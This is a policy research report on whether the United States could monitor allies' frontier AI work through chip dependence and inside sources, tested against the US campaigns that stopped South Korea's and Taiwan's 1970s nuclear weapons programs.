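# Alliance dependence and inside sources as a way to monitor allied AI development

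## The question and its background

Powerful states often sell or lend their allies things that are hard to get elsewhere, such as military protection, loans, reactor fuel and computer chips. The stronger state in such an unequal alliance is the patron. Because the ally has to order parts and fuel from the patron, the patron can see much of what the ally is building. Dependence also gives the patron leverage, the power to make another government change course by threatening to withhold something that government needs. The patron may also have inside sources, people with direct knowledge of a program who pass information to a foreign government. Some are recruited, some volunteer, and some are merely talkative. Together, dependence and inside sources let the patron monitor an ally without asking its permission. The United States used this combination against nuclear weapons work in South Korea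 and Taiwan in the 1970s and 1980s.

Under the proposal, Washington would track what allied governments and companies buy for their AI projects, especially chips, and get information from people who work on or fund those projects. If it learned of something it thought dangerous, such as a secret effort to train a model for military hacking, it would threaten to cut off chips, access to American models or, in the extreme, military protection. This arrangement could serve as a stopgap while there is no AI treaty or, in a bolder version, replace treaty inspections among allies altogether. In either case, the ally may be able to retaliate, because some allies make parts that American AI companies cannot do without. A dependent country's power to hurt its patron is called counter-leverage.

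### Four jobs

A monitoring system has to detect, prove, stop and reassure, and a system can do one of these well while failing at another.

Detection means learning in time that the work is going on. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, ask for warning that is both "early", coming before the violator gains a meaningful advantage, and "reliable", meaning very likely to come.

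Proof is harder, because a single engineer's account may satisfy an intelligence agency and still be useless in a meeting with the ally's president, who could deny it, or because quoting it would expose the engineer. The patron needs either evidence it can show the ally or enough confidence to act without showing any.

Stopping an ally's AI work requires power over its government and a willingness to use that power on a friend. Reassurance requires convincing other countries that the ally is complying. Suppose the United States and China had agreed to limit AI and China suspected Japan of cheating. A Chinese official would have little reason to accept an American assurance about Japan, especially one based on a source the United States refused to name.

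### What a frontier model takes to build

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. Developers train one by having computers adjust a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, until the model predicts text and solves problems well. Training mainly requires compute, the processing power of specialized chips in data centers. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 arithmetic operations in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. At ordinary efficiency, a run of that size would occupy some 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for about three months. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training compute has grown fivefold each year since 2020.

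Because chips differ, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total performance. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, holds about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The biggest sites draw nearly a gigawatt of electricity, roughly as much as a million American homes, and take about two years to build. The Epoch researcher Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic, a leading American developer, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

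Developers also need data, including text, code and, increasingly, the output of other models. They need researchers who know which training methods work and how to keep a large run from failing.

Computing hardware is easier to monitor than data and training methods. Chips leave sales records, and a gigawatt data center is visible from orbit, while data and methods can fit on a disk or in someone's head. A better training method can also let a developer do the same work with fewer chips. An outsider counting hardware would miss that improvement, but a colleague of the person who made it might notice, which is the best reason for wanting inside sources.

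### Where the developers are

Most of the leading developers are American. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, leaving less than a fifth for all other countries. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the two highest scores on Epoch's index of general capability in November 2026.

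China leads in open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download and run. According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the best of them on December 3, 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score that an Anthropic model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap depends on the index used. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) cites another index on which Kimi trailed only one model in the world at its October launch. Such rankings cover only public models, so a laboratory may be further ahead than its products suggest.

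*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) describes much of the world as dependent on the US government's whims for access to frontier AI. In June 2026, Washington temporarily cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models. But an ally that loses access to the best American model can download a Chinese one that is about three months behind. It would still need chips to run that model, so control over chips probably gives the US more leverage than control over access to models.

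Allied AI programs, meaning advanced AI development by the governments or companies of US treaty allies and close security partners, trail those of the United States and China. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese capabilities on its own. More than 60 countries have published national AI strategies, but only a handful have put dedicated public money into compute, according to the World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026).

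The South Korean government has two AI development efforts. In June 2025 it launched a competition to build a national model with at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). Three contestants remain: LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the startup Upstage. A separate frontier program will start in March 2027 with 4.7 trillion won, about $3.5 billion (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). Its budget is a little over a third of what Anthropic spent on compute in one quarter. Companies outside the competition may also be worth watching. Motif Technologies, which the ministry eliminated in August 2026, had scored 47 on a standard index, compared with 37 for the best of the three remaining contestants (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national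 AI model project after elimination*).

Japan's main project is Noetra, a company whose core members are SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda. The government has committed up to 1 trillion yen (about $6.2 billion) over five years, as Chen (2026) reports in *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative*. Noetra plans to begin operating a data center with about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips in June 2028, according to NEC's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026). On the rough guess that one Rubin chip has the computing power of ten H100s, the site will have less than a fifth of the capacity that Colossus 2 already has. It could still carry out a training run of several times 10^26 operations in three months, which was frontier scale in 2025.

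Elsewhere, companies run most of the programs. France has Mistral AI, which trains its own models in Paris. Canada has Cohere, a Toronto developer that sells mainly to businesses. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but an American owner, so Washington can reach it without diplomacy. In the United Arab Emirates, a security partner without a defense treaty, a state research institute in Abu Dhabi has released the Falcon models. Taiwan's government funded TAIDE, which adapted an American open-weight model to Taiwanese usage.

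Several governments say they want "sovereign" AI, free of foreign control. A Stanford report that Chang (2026) summarizes in *Sovereign AI promises independence, but often deepens reliance on US vendors* found that the packages sold by Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI often leave buyers dependent on them. The buyer decides where the machines are located and whose law applies to them, but the underlying technology remains American, which is useful if the United States wants to monitor the buyer's AI development.

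The larger difficulty is that a system for monitoring allies covers only countries that trail in AI development, not American companies or China. Such a system would matter most if the leaders slowed down, because an ally with enough chips could then catch up with or pass them, and both the American and Chinese governments would want to know.

### How states check a treaty

Treaty verification means checking that states comply with an agreement, using the declarations, inspections and monitoring it provides for. Each state first declares what it has, and inspectors then visit the declared sites to check the declarations. Governments also look for anything undeclared using their own satellites, intercepts and other remote sensing, known as national technical means. Whistleblowers can report things that inspectors and satellites miss.

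Wasil and colleagues list ten methods for verifying an agreement on AI, ranging from inspections of data centers and chip factories to chips that report their own location. They extend "national technical means" to include whistleblowers, customs records, energy use and financial data, because a state can use all of these without the suspect's consent. By that definition, the patron's methods are a form of verification that already works without a treaty. The paper also describes ways to evade each of these methods. A state can put a data center underground and pump its heat into a lake, pay through shell companies, make its own chips or use old ones, and keep the staff small to prevent leaks. It might also physically stop employees from contacting anyone. The paper suggests countering this with regular staff interviews, but these require access that a patron relying on secret sources does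 not have.

No treaty now limits the development of frontier AI. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not limit AI capabilities. The *Summary* of verification methods from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that favors halting advanced AI development, treats an agreement as hypothetical, beginning with the words "If world leaders agree". An ally that trains a powerful model today therefore breaks no international promise. The patron can object only that it dislikes the project, and other allies may reasonably ask why that should settle the matter.

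### The nuclear rules

Nuclear weapons do have such a treaty, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970 and has 191 parties, according to *Legally bound* from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It recognizes five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The other 186 parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and Article III requires each of them to accept IAEA safeguards. The treaty does not require the five to accept safeguards, though all have volunteered some civilian sites for them, according to the Arms Control Association.

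Safeguards work like an audit. The state reports how much nuclear material it has and where, and IAEA inspectors check its records, measure the stock, and install seals and cameras to detect whether anyone moves material between visits. Routine inspections under the standard agreement cover only certain points in a plant through which material is expected to flow. For decades this system dealt mainly with what states had declared. In 1991 inspectors uncovered a covert weapons program in Iraq, a party to the treaty, and in 1995 the agency's board reaffirmed that safeguards should test whether declarations were complete as well as correct, according to the US Department of Energy (2021). An optional Additional Protocol now gives inspectors wider access in states that accept it, usually on 24 hours' notice. These broader powers did not exist in the 1970s, when finding an undeclared laboratory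 was a task for intelligence services.

The agency can do little by itself to stop a violator. Its board may suspend assistance or demand the return of material, and the UN Security Council may impose sanctions, as the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium explains. But no other body reassures governments as well. Each year the agency publishes its conclusions about each group of states. For 2024, it found that all nuclear material in 75 states remained in peaceful use, but for 61 others it could conclude this only about declared material, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports. Even a government that distrusts the United States can give these findings some weight.

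### Plutonium, reprocessing and export controls

A nuclear bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. In the early 1970s, the established way to enrich uranium required enormous plants that only the five nuclear-weapon states had. Many more countries could obtain plutonium, because every reactor that burns ordinary uranium fuel makes some. The common form of uranium absorbs a neutron and within days turns into plutonium, which stays in the spent fuel among intensely radioactive waste.

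Reprocessing separates plutonium from spent reactor fuel. Operators working by remote control behind thick shielding cut up the fuel, dissolve it in nitric acid and extract the plutonium with a solvent. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for one bomb. A country with reactors but no reprocessing plant has plutonium it cannot use, and acquiring a plant brings it much closer to a weapon. India showed this in 1974, when it tested a device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

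Reprocessing also had a respectable civilian use, since power companies expected to use the recovered plutonium as fuel. A government could therefore openly seek to buy a plant. Its patron could easily detect the purchase but would struggle to prove what the plant was for. This problem is even harder with AI chips because, as MIRI points out, most chips that run AI models can also train them.

After the Indian test, the supplier countries tightened their export controls, the laws that require government permission to transfer goods, software or technology to foreigners. A 1974 "trigger list" named the nuclear items that suppliers should sell only under safeguards, and a group of exporters began to agree on voluntary guidelines. Carl Robichaud tells this history in his essay *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* (2023), excerpted on the history site Bunk. He calls the treaty in its early years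 "more signal than barrier" and gives much of the credit for what followed to the two superpowers, which pressed their own allies. He describes these arrangements as transactional, because an ally that wanted protection had to give up its nuclear ambitions.

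## South Korea's nuclear weapons program in the 1970s

Park Chung-hee, the general who ruled South Korea from 1961 to 1979, relied on American troops but did not trust them to stay. In 1970 the Nixon administration decided to withdraw 20,000 of the 63,000 American soldiers in the country, over Park's strong objections. In early 1972 Park secretly told trusted officials to obtain the technology for nuclear weapons (Hong 2023, *Comparing Contexts*).

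The Agency for Defense Development, a military research body, ran the program as Project 890. At first, only one physicist and an explosives technician worked on the warhead. Park authorized a full design effort in December 1974, and about fifty people eventually worked on warheads, while a much larger group worked on missiles to carry them. *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* (Hayes and Moon, 2011) takes these details from a June 1978 CIA study.

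South Korea's main difficulty was obtaining plutonium. It was building American power reactors at Kori, near Pusan, and negotiating to buy Canadian ones. It also wanted a small reprocessing plant from France. The whole plan therefore depended on foreign sellers, and much of it on foreign loans.

### How Washington found out

In July 1974, two months after India's nuclear test, the American embassy in Seoul reported a "visceral feeling" that senior Korean defense planners wanted to be able to build nuclear weapons eventually. *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr, 2017), a collection of declassified documents, describes the embassy's evidence. Embassy staff had talked to Korean diplomats and read a newspaper editorial. An official in the Foreign Ministry's treaties office had told them that the defense ministry and the Korean intelligence service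 opposed ratifying the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which South Korea had signed in 1968. The ambassador, Philip Habib, acknowledged that this evidence was weak. He based the judgment on Korea's growing independence in defense matters and its doubts about American protection.

The United States also got information from people who sold or regulated nuclear equipment. American diplomats at the IAEA in Vienna reported that Korean experts were looking at reprocessing technology in Western Europe. Canada's ambassador in Seoul told Habib's successor, Richard Sneider, that the Koreans were anxious to buy a research reactor, and that Canada was reluctant to sell them one because they might divert its plutonium to military use.

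By November 1974 the evidence was much stronger. Winston Lord, an aide to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, co-signed an "alert report" on the program. According to Burr's summary of the report, Park had let reporters in Seoul know that his scientists were under orders to have atomic bombs ready by 1977. He had also asked for long-range missiles at an industrial conference, and US intelligence had learned of the negotiations with France. The most incriminating statement came from Park, the head of the program, and presumably reached the Americans through someone who had heard it.

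France itself confirmed the sale when Xavier de Nazelle, a French diplomat, told the director of the US arms control agency that his country was negotiating to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan. France at first regarded the Korean deal as ordinary business, and the supplier countries were already discussing common export rules, so he betrayed no one by disclosing it. The US embassy in Seoul then pulled together its own information and reported a "strong presumption" that South Korea had decided to begin developing a nuclear weapon.

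The intelligence agencies finished a joint assessment on January 24, 1975, which remained entirely secret until the government released a redacted version in October 2024. The CIA's *South Korean Capabilities for Nuclear Weapons Development* (1975) explained how dependence would help to expose cheating. The American reactors ran on enriched uranium that South Korea had to import. To make weapons-grade plutonium, the operators would have to change the fuel much more often than normal, and fuel suppliers and inspectors would quickly notice the extra consumption. The Canadian power reactor would be harder to monitor because it used natural uranium and could be refueled while running.

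South Korea's spending would have been a poor clue that it had a nuclear weapons program. The analysts thought a small program, producing one or two weapons a year, might cost $200 million over a decade, and the country planned to spend about $1 billion on defense in 1975 alone.

The Americans were much less sure how soon South Korea could have a bomb. Lord's report had given 1980 as the date if Seoul violated safeguards. The January analysts considered a slower route, in which South Korea would copy a Canadian reactor and run the copy outside safeguards, and thought this would take at least ten years to produce a device. When the State Department passed this estimate to the embassy in March, it wrote that South Korea could have nuclear weapons "within" ten years, which sounds much more urgent. In either case the warning was early, since American officials had the alert report before Park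 authorized the full warhead effort.

Some of the evidence is still secret. The government has cut most of the details from the embassy's summary and released Sneider (1975), *US Department of State Cable, ROK Nuclear Reprocessing; Canadian Approach*, only in heavily redacted form. Records of several important meetings with Korean and French diplomats were also wholly or partly closed when Burr published his collection.

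There may also have been sources that nobody has named. Hong writes that the CIA's Seoul station reported Park's intentions in the summer of 1974, somewhat earlier than Burr dates the first intelligence. A headline in the National Security Archive's *Stopping Korea from Going Nuclear, Part II* (2017) credits Richard Lawless, a CIA officer in Seoul, with discovering the program in early 1975, but Kissinger's aides had known of it for at least two months by then. Lawless has since published a memoir, *Hunting Nukes*. Reviewing it in *Professional Reading*, Oleson (2023) writes that someone tipped Lawless off about Park's nuclear plans, but warns that Lawless uses the book partly to settle scores with former colleagues. An interview notice from AFIO (2023), an association of former intelligence officers, describes a CIA operation that "penetrated" the program, a word that usually means having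 someone inside.

The 1978 study also suggests an inside source. It describes quarrels among the warhead designers and tests of a reduced-scale rocket motor, and it names officials who had turned against the project. These details would have been hard to learn unless somebody close to the work had disclosed them. Still, the open record does not identify a recruited scientist in South Korea, although it does in Taiwan. It shows instead that the Americans learned from a president who talked too freely, a treaty official, and French and Canadian diplomats who exchanged information with them.

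### The pressure on Seoul

The State Department decided in March 1975 to discourage the program and to block the technology it needed. Sneider, the U.S. ambassador in Seoul, wanted to go further than his instructions and urged a "direct, early, and firm" approach. But Washington first spent several months closing off the ways South Korea could get around an American refusal.

Canada secured South Korea's commitment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It was selling South Korea a CANDU power reactor and wanted the treaty ratified first. South Korea ratified it in April 1975. According to a Canadian diplomat, Park agreed largely because of Canadian pressure over the reactor.

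American officials meanwhile tried to limit the fuel South Korea could reprocess. They read the existing US-Korean nuclear agreement as giving Washington a veto over reprocessing fuel from American-supplied reactors, and that summer Seoul accepted this reading. Canada negotiated a similar veto for fuel from its own reactors. If South Korea kept its word, the French plant would have very little fuel to reprocess.

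France resisted less than expected. Its representative on the IAEA's board said there was little money in reprocessing sales, and that France would not object to South Korea cancelling the purchase if someone repaid the French company Saint-Gobain. *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*, a mid-1975 memo to Kissinger from National Security Council staff members Lodal and Elliott, estimated the repayment at about $4 million. Lodal and Elliott thought South Korea would probably defer the plant to protect its power reactors. They were pessimistic about the longer term, because South Korea would still want a bomb and could look for another supplier or build a plant itself.

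The main threat concerned Kori-II, the country's second American-built power reactor. The Export-Import Bank, the US government's lender for buyers of American exports, planned to help finance it, and Congress had to be consulted. The responsible committees had made clear they were unlikely to approve the credits unless Seoul gave up the French plant. Sneider could therefore present the threat as a warning about Congress, which was true and put less strain on the alliance.

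Sneider delivered the request to the science minister in August. On September 8, Acting Foreign Minister Lho Shin-yong refused. He said that the plant was for study and research and that cancelling it would destroy Korea's credibility with France. He also asked why Washington objected to Korea's small plant when Japan was acquiring a much bigger one and had not yet ratified the treaty. Sneider replied that Seoul was endangering the Kori-II loan. His best answer on Japan, given in October, was that it did not border North Korea. This may have been sound strategy, but Korean officials took it to mean that Washington trusted Japan but not Korea.

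South Korea also offered inspections. A science ministry official told the State Department that the plant would operate under IAEA safeguards and be open to American inspectors. Myron Kratzer, a senior State Department official, answered that Washington was worried about having a plutonium facility in South Korea at all, however good the safeguards. Inspectors could report a seizure of plutonium only after the government had taken it. The United States was therefore using its leverage to keep South Korea from having the plant.

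In October Deputy Secretary of State Robert Ingersoll raised the issue with the Korean ambassador in Washington, Hahm Pyong-choon. Hahm argued that the plant was too small to matter for weapons. The Americans replied that in a year of uninterrupted operation it could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about three Nagasaki-type bombs. Hahm conceded that the point was "devastating" and said his government might have to cancel if Washington insisted. The argument needed no secret source, since anyone who knew the plant's capacity could make the calculation. It made Park's intentions less important, though it did not show what they were.

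Although the ambassador had been persuaded, Lho told Sneider on October 23 that the government had decided it could not cancel. The following month, in the memo *Korean Reprocessing*, Habib and Lord (1975) told Kissinger that they detected "an element of bluff" and recommended pressing harder. They proposed telling Seoul outright that it would lose $249 million in credits for Kori-II if it went ahead. They also wanted Canada to make a parallel appeal, and the United States to tell France formally that it had concluded South Korea was secretly developing a weapon. Their plan left existing fuel contracts alone and excluded any threat to the security relationship.

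The State Department's scientific affairs bureau pointed out that Park might not have decided to build a bomb and might only want the option. It questioned how far Washington could legitimately push a treaty member to abandon a small plant that looked consistent with peaceful use. The intelligence bureau thought the distinction mattered little, because South Korea would need the plant to make a weapon in either case. Habib and Lord also recognized that their leverage was limited, because French companies were discussing the sale of two power reactors to Seoul and each alternative supplier weakened American threats.

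Kissinger chose stronger opposition on December 2, and by January 14, 1976, the Korean position had shifted. In a cable that the State Department (1976) relayed to its embassy in Ottawa, Sneider reported that Deputy Prime Minister Nam had told him Seoul had come a "long way" toward dropping the plant. Nam was worried because the Canadian reactor agreement had to be signed by January 26, and an American delegation was not due until January 22. He warned that the Blue House, Park's office, would blame the United States if Canada refused to sign. Sneider denied that Canada was acting under American pressure, though his superiors had proposed enlisting Canada two months earlier.

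South Korea gave in that month, assuring Canada in writing that it was not pursuing the reprocessing plant, and the reactor sale went ahead the next day, according to The Diplomat's *South Korea's First Attempt at Going Nuclear* (2023). Kissinger agreed with the Canadian foreign minister that the allies had struck a "knockout blow", History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions* reports.

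### Why Park gave way

Historians disagree about how much the threats accomplished. The Korean side of the story is incomplete because many of the program's records are missing or hard to access, according to the Wilson Center's *Excavating South Korea's Nuclear History*. Much of what is known about Park's reasoning comes from American files and later interviews.

Hong attributes Park's retreat to reassurance as well as coercion. Sneider had warned that a purely heavy-handed approach would frighten Seoul, and in 1975 senior American officials repeated their promises to defend the country, transferred aircraft and said the troops would stay. Hayes and Moon consider these demonstrations of commitment the main reason for the retreat. The timing gives some reason to doubt that reassurance alone was enough. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger met Park in late August 1975, and Seoul then twice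 refused to cancel the plant, in September and October. It changed its position when it was close to losing both the Canadian contract and the Kori-II loan.

Choi and Lee (2024), in *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers*, suggest that Park was using the program to bargain. In their account, his government had signaled before January 1976 that it would give up the program in return for compensation, and delayed the formal decision while it discussed what it would receive. A program that is valuable mainly as a bargaining chip is easier to stop than one a leader thinks he needs to survive, but compensating an ally for stopping also rewards it for having started. Choi and Lee also judge that Washington would have found it much harder to stop the program without Canadian support.

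Project 890 continued after the plant was cancelled, until Park suspended it in December 1976. By then American officials had told Korean leaders that the program threatened the alliance itself, which went further than Habib and Lord had proposed. The CIA's analysts thought the program's failings had made the decision easier. Quarrels and technical incompetence had kept the warhead group from making much progress, and Park saw no immediate need for a bomb. South Korea might have resisted American pressure more if the program had been succeeding.

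Lawless doubts that the episode could be repeated. In *Seoul's Current Nuclear Weapons Dilemma* (2023), he writes that any new Korean program would probably be open from the start and that American resistance would matter "only up to a point".

### What continued after the suspension

Hayes and Moon report that when the CIA reassessed the program in June 1978, its analysts found no evidence of current work on weapon design or fabrication, attempts to acquire enrichment or reprocessing, or stockpiled plutonium or enriched uranium. The suspension had held for eighteen months on the parts of a bomb program that are hardest to replace.

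Much of the rest of the program had survived under other names. The warhead designers had moved to research on conventional high explosives, which would be useful if the nuclear program resumed because a plutonium bomb uses explosives to crush a metal core evenly from all sides. South Korea had bought some of the cameras and other instruments needed to test such a system, and the CIA was not certain where they were. Missile work had resumed in September 1977. In April 1978, engineers began test-firing a Nike Hercules, an American anti-aircraft missile, that they had modified to hit targets on the ground.

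A buyer with something to hide from its ally will buy elsewhere or do without where it can, and South Korea's missile engineers did both. When the United States opposed their purchase of an American plant for making rocket propellant, they bought the manufacturing technology from a French company. They decided against using American technology to modify the missile's tracking radar, because asking for it might have exposed the program, and improved the onboard guidance electronics instead.

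American policy had also revived South Korea's motive to build a bomb. Washington had asked Park to rely on its protection, but in January 1977, within a week of taking office, President Jimmy Carter ordered a plan to withdraw US nuclear weapons from South Korea. He also intended to bring ground troops home. Carter reversed the troop withdrawal in 1979, after about 1,500 soldiers had left. CIA analysts expected that a loss of confidence in American protection would strengthen the South Koreans who wanted a bomb.

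A change of government finally ended the remaining projects. Chun Doo-hwan, a general who seized power after Park's assassination, was unusually exposed to American leverage because he had a weak claim to power at home and badly wanted recognition from the Reagan administration. In 1981 he scrapped the remaining weapons and missile work and cut back the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, the civilian laboratory that had sought reprocessing technology.

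### The experiments disclosed in 2004

Scientists at that institute separated a small amount of plutonium the next year, and in 2000 others there used lasers to enrich uranium. South Korea reported neither experiment to the IAEA at the time, although its safeguards agreement required it to. The agency's director general told its board in November 2004 that the first experiment had produced about 0.7 grams of plutonium and the second about 0.2 grams of enriched uranium, far less than a bomb needs. Seoul said the scientists had acted without the government's knowledge.

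The Additional Protocol contributed directly to the discovery. It took effect in South Korea in February 2004, and that August, while preparing its first declaration under the new rules, the government told the agency about the laser work. Before the protocol took effect, Seoul had refused inspectors' requests to visit the laser laboratory. The plutonium experiment had begun to come to light separately, through traces of plutonium in samples that inspectors wiped from surfaces at the old reactor site in 1997. In this case, formal inspection, backed by a legal duty to declare, exposed work that had stayed hidden for up to 22 years.

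In 1978, CIA analysts noticed that South Korea had bought laser systems suggesting a small enrichment effort, and Hayes and Moon trace the later laser experiments back to that period. It is still unclear whether anyone in Washington knew of the experiments before Seoul declared them. This makes it hard to accept Hayes and Moon's broader conclusion that South Korea could not have run a secret weapons program without the United States quickly finding out. Their conclusion is well supported for Project 890, which needed a French plant, Canadian reactors and hundreds of staff. But the laser experiments were run by a few scientists using equipment they already had, so foreign suppliers had nothing to notice.

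## Taiwan's nuclear weapons program, 1966–1988

In 1978, American inspectors in Taiwan came across laser enrichment research. By then, after twelve years of tips, protests and promises, they were visiting the island's laboratories regularly. The visits did not end the program. Each time the United States discovered suspicious work, Taiwan promised to stop, but within months or a few years the United States discovered more.

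Taiwan depended on the United States even more than South Korea did. Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist government had fled to the island in 1949 after losing the Chinese civil war, and the US Seventh Fleet protected it from the Communists on the mainland. When the mainland government tested a nuclear weapon in 1964, Chiang's government doubted that American nuclear forces would deter an attack. In 1966 Chiang started a secret project to lay the groundwork for a bomb, as Cheung recounts in *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*. The Chungshan institute, a research body under the defense ministry, ran the project. The Institute of Nuclear Energy Research, which presented its work as civilian, shared the Chungshan institute's site and security perimeter.

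### Tips from a historian and a diplomat

In June 1966 Hsu Cho-yun, a history professor with good contacts in Taiwan's security bureaucracy, told the American embassy in Taipei that Chiang was behind the weapons effort and that the Chungshan institute was at the center of it. He added that General T'ang Chun-po, a vice minister of defense, considered the project impractical. *New Archival Evidence on Taiwanese "Nuclear Intentions", 1966-1976* (Burr, 1999), which summarizes the embassy's report, says Hsu may well have been right about Chiang. But he may have been wrong about T'ang, since five years later the embassy's science adviser, Bruce Billings, named the general as one of only two officials who had wanted a West German reactor that made unusually large amounts of plutonium (*GRC's Atomic Weapons Program*, Thomas, 1971).

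The embassy in Taipei wanted to block the sale of that reactor. The State Department answered that it could not object in good faith if the contract included IAEA safeguards. The deal failed anyway, apparently because Chiang's science adviser, the physicist Wu Ta-you, persuaded him that the military's plan cost too much and would lead to a confrontation with the United States. If so, Taiwan's dependence on the United States restrained Chiang before Washington had threatened anything.

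In 1969 Taiwan bought a research reactor from Canada, the same model that made the plutonium for India's 1974 test. American analysts thought the reactor could produce enough plutonium for two weapons a year. Taiwan still needed a way to separate the plutonium from the spent fuel.

In November 1972 E. Abel, the science counselor at the West German embassy, revealed Taiwan's next attempt when he told the State Department that Taiwan was discussing a reprocessing plant with a German company. Like the French diplomat who later disclosed the Korean sale, he thought the deal was proper. The United States protested in Bonn and Taipei. Victor Cheng, a senior official of Taiwan's Atomic Energy Council, described the plant as small, but the Americans had information that it could process fifty tons of fuel a year. In February 1973 the company withdrew under pressure from the West German foreign ministry,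 and Taiwan's foreign minister, Shen Chang-huan, told the American ambassador that his government had decided not to buy the plant. By October, American officials had learned that Taiwan was talking to Belgian and French companies.

The United States then sent a study team of nuclear specialists and diplomats. Officially they came to discuss cooperation, but State Department cables show that they were also supposed to collect "information about identity and progress" of the group in Taiwan that wanted nuclear weapons. The team picked up hints that parts of Taiwan's government saw reprocessing as a way to keep a military option open. Shen assured them that Taiwan had "definitely dropped" the idea of a plant. William Gleysteen, the embassy's second-ranking diplomat and a member of the team, would not guarantee that the effort was over.

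American analysts disagreed about Taiwan's intentions. An intelligence estimate of November 1972 concluded that Taiwan intended to develop the ability to build and test a bomb but probably would not go on to build one. The following April, the State Department's intelligence bureau found no plans for systematic weapons development, and department scientists conceded the "difficulty of negative proofs". After returning from Taipei, Billings assured the department that the program was harmless. By 1974 the CIA had concluded that Taiwan was running its program "with a weapon option clearly in mind" and could build a device in about five years (quoted in Taipei Times, 1999). Taiwan probably wanted the ability to make a bomb quickly rather than a bomb itself, and that intention was hard to prove.

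### The IAEA and the pledge of September 1976

After the mainland government took over China's seat at the United Nations in 1971, the IAEA came under pressure to end its contacts with Taiwan. Its staff kept inspecting "discreetly" under a three-way agreement with Taiwan and the United States, according to a memo by Van Doren, an official of the US arms control agency. If the IAEA had to leave, the United States would automatically regain the right to carry out safeguards itself.

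Even so, the agency provided some of the most important evidence. In the summer of 1976 its head of safeguards, Rudolph Rometsch, inspected the Canadian reactor and the facilities around it, and his findings raised concern that the nuclear institute was secretly reprocessing fuel. Meanwhile, US embassies were reporting that Taiwan was again negotiating for a reprocessing plant. *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) gives the fullest account of the confrontations that followed.

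When the story reached the newspapers, two officials of the arms control agency told members of Congress that the evidence for actual reprocessing was "not so clear". *Briefing on Taiwanese Reprocessing* (Malone, 1976) reports that they were cross-checking readings of krypton-85, a radioactive gas that escapes when operators cut up and dissolve spent fuel. That would take a couple of months, but they expected the IAEA's latest inspection results within about a week. Treaty inspectors could answer the question much sooner here than national technical means.

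The State Department was more confident about what Taiwan was trying to buy, because it had "conclusive evidence" of a secret program to acquire reprocessing technology. In September it demanded that no reprocessing take place on the island. On September 12 Taiwan replied that it would "henceforth not engage in any activities relating to reprocessing". Ambassador Leonard Unger then obtained the same assurance from Premier Chiang Ching-kuo, who had taken power when his father, Chiang Kai-shek, died in 1975. A few days later the cabinet publicly declared that Taiwan did not intend to develop nuclear weapons.

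The State Department had told Unger not to express satisfaction with any assurances, so that Washington could keep investigating. In October Chiang offered to pay for American scientists to live in Taiwan and work "anywhere in the nuclear field". Unger worried that resident experts would make it look as if Washington lacked confidence in the IAEA's inspectors, so he suggested periodic visits by expert teams instead. By early January 1977, before the first team arrived, the department had learned that the nuclear institute was in touch with a Dutch company about reprocessing.

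### American and international inspectors in 1977

The team visited in January. When its members explained how restrictive American policy had become, the institute's leaders "sat in deep silence for several minutes". In a memo to the White House, *U.S. Nuclear Team's Findings re ROC*, Oksenberg (1977) reported the team's main conclusion, that Taiwan would be able to detonate a device in two to four years unless the United States acted.

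An IAEA inspector then discovered an opening in the pond where the Canadian reactor's spent fuel cooled. The agency's safeguards did not cover the opening, so operators could have removed fuel rods through it for secret reprocessing. According to *The Taiwanese Nuclear Case* (Burr, 2007), Taiwanese officials had apparently tried to hide it. The inspectors had found no sign of diverted fuel. At a meeting in Tokyo in March, someone who was most likely the inspector described the discovery to a member of the American team.

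The two sets of inspectors complemented each other. IAEA staff knew the reactor well and could spot an irregularity. The American team could examine the purpose of the work as well as the nuclear material, and the US government could press for changes because it supplied most of the enriched uranium for Taiwan's power reactors.

On March 26 the State Department sent Unger a script for a meeting with Chiang. Unger was to tell him that much of the institute's work had "far greater relevance to a nuclear explosive research program" than to electricity. Taiwan was to suspend the reactor, send all its plutonium to the United States, and give up enrichment and the production of heavy water, which reactors of the Canadian type need. It was also to drop any other project that Washington, after consultation, judged useful for a bomb. Unger asked what he should say if Chiang wanted to see the evidence.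 The department's answer was still unavailable when Burr published the documents.

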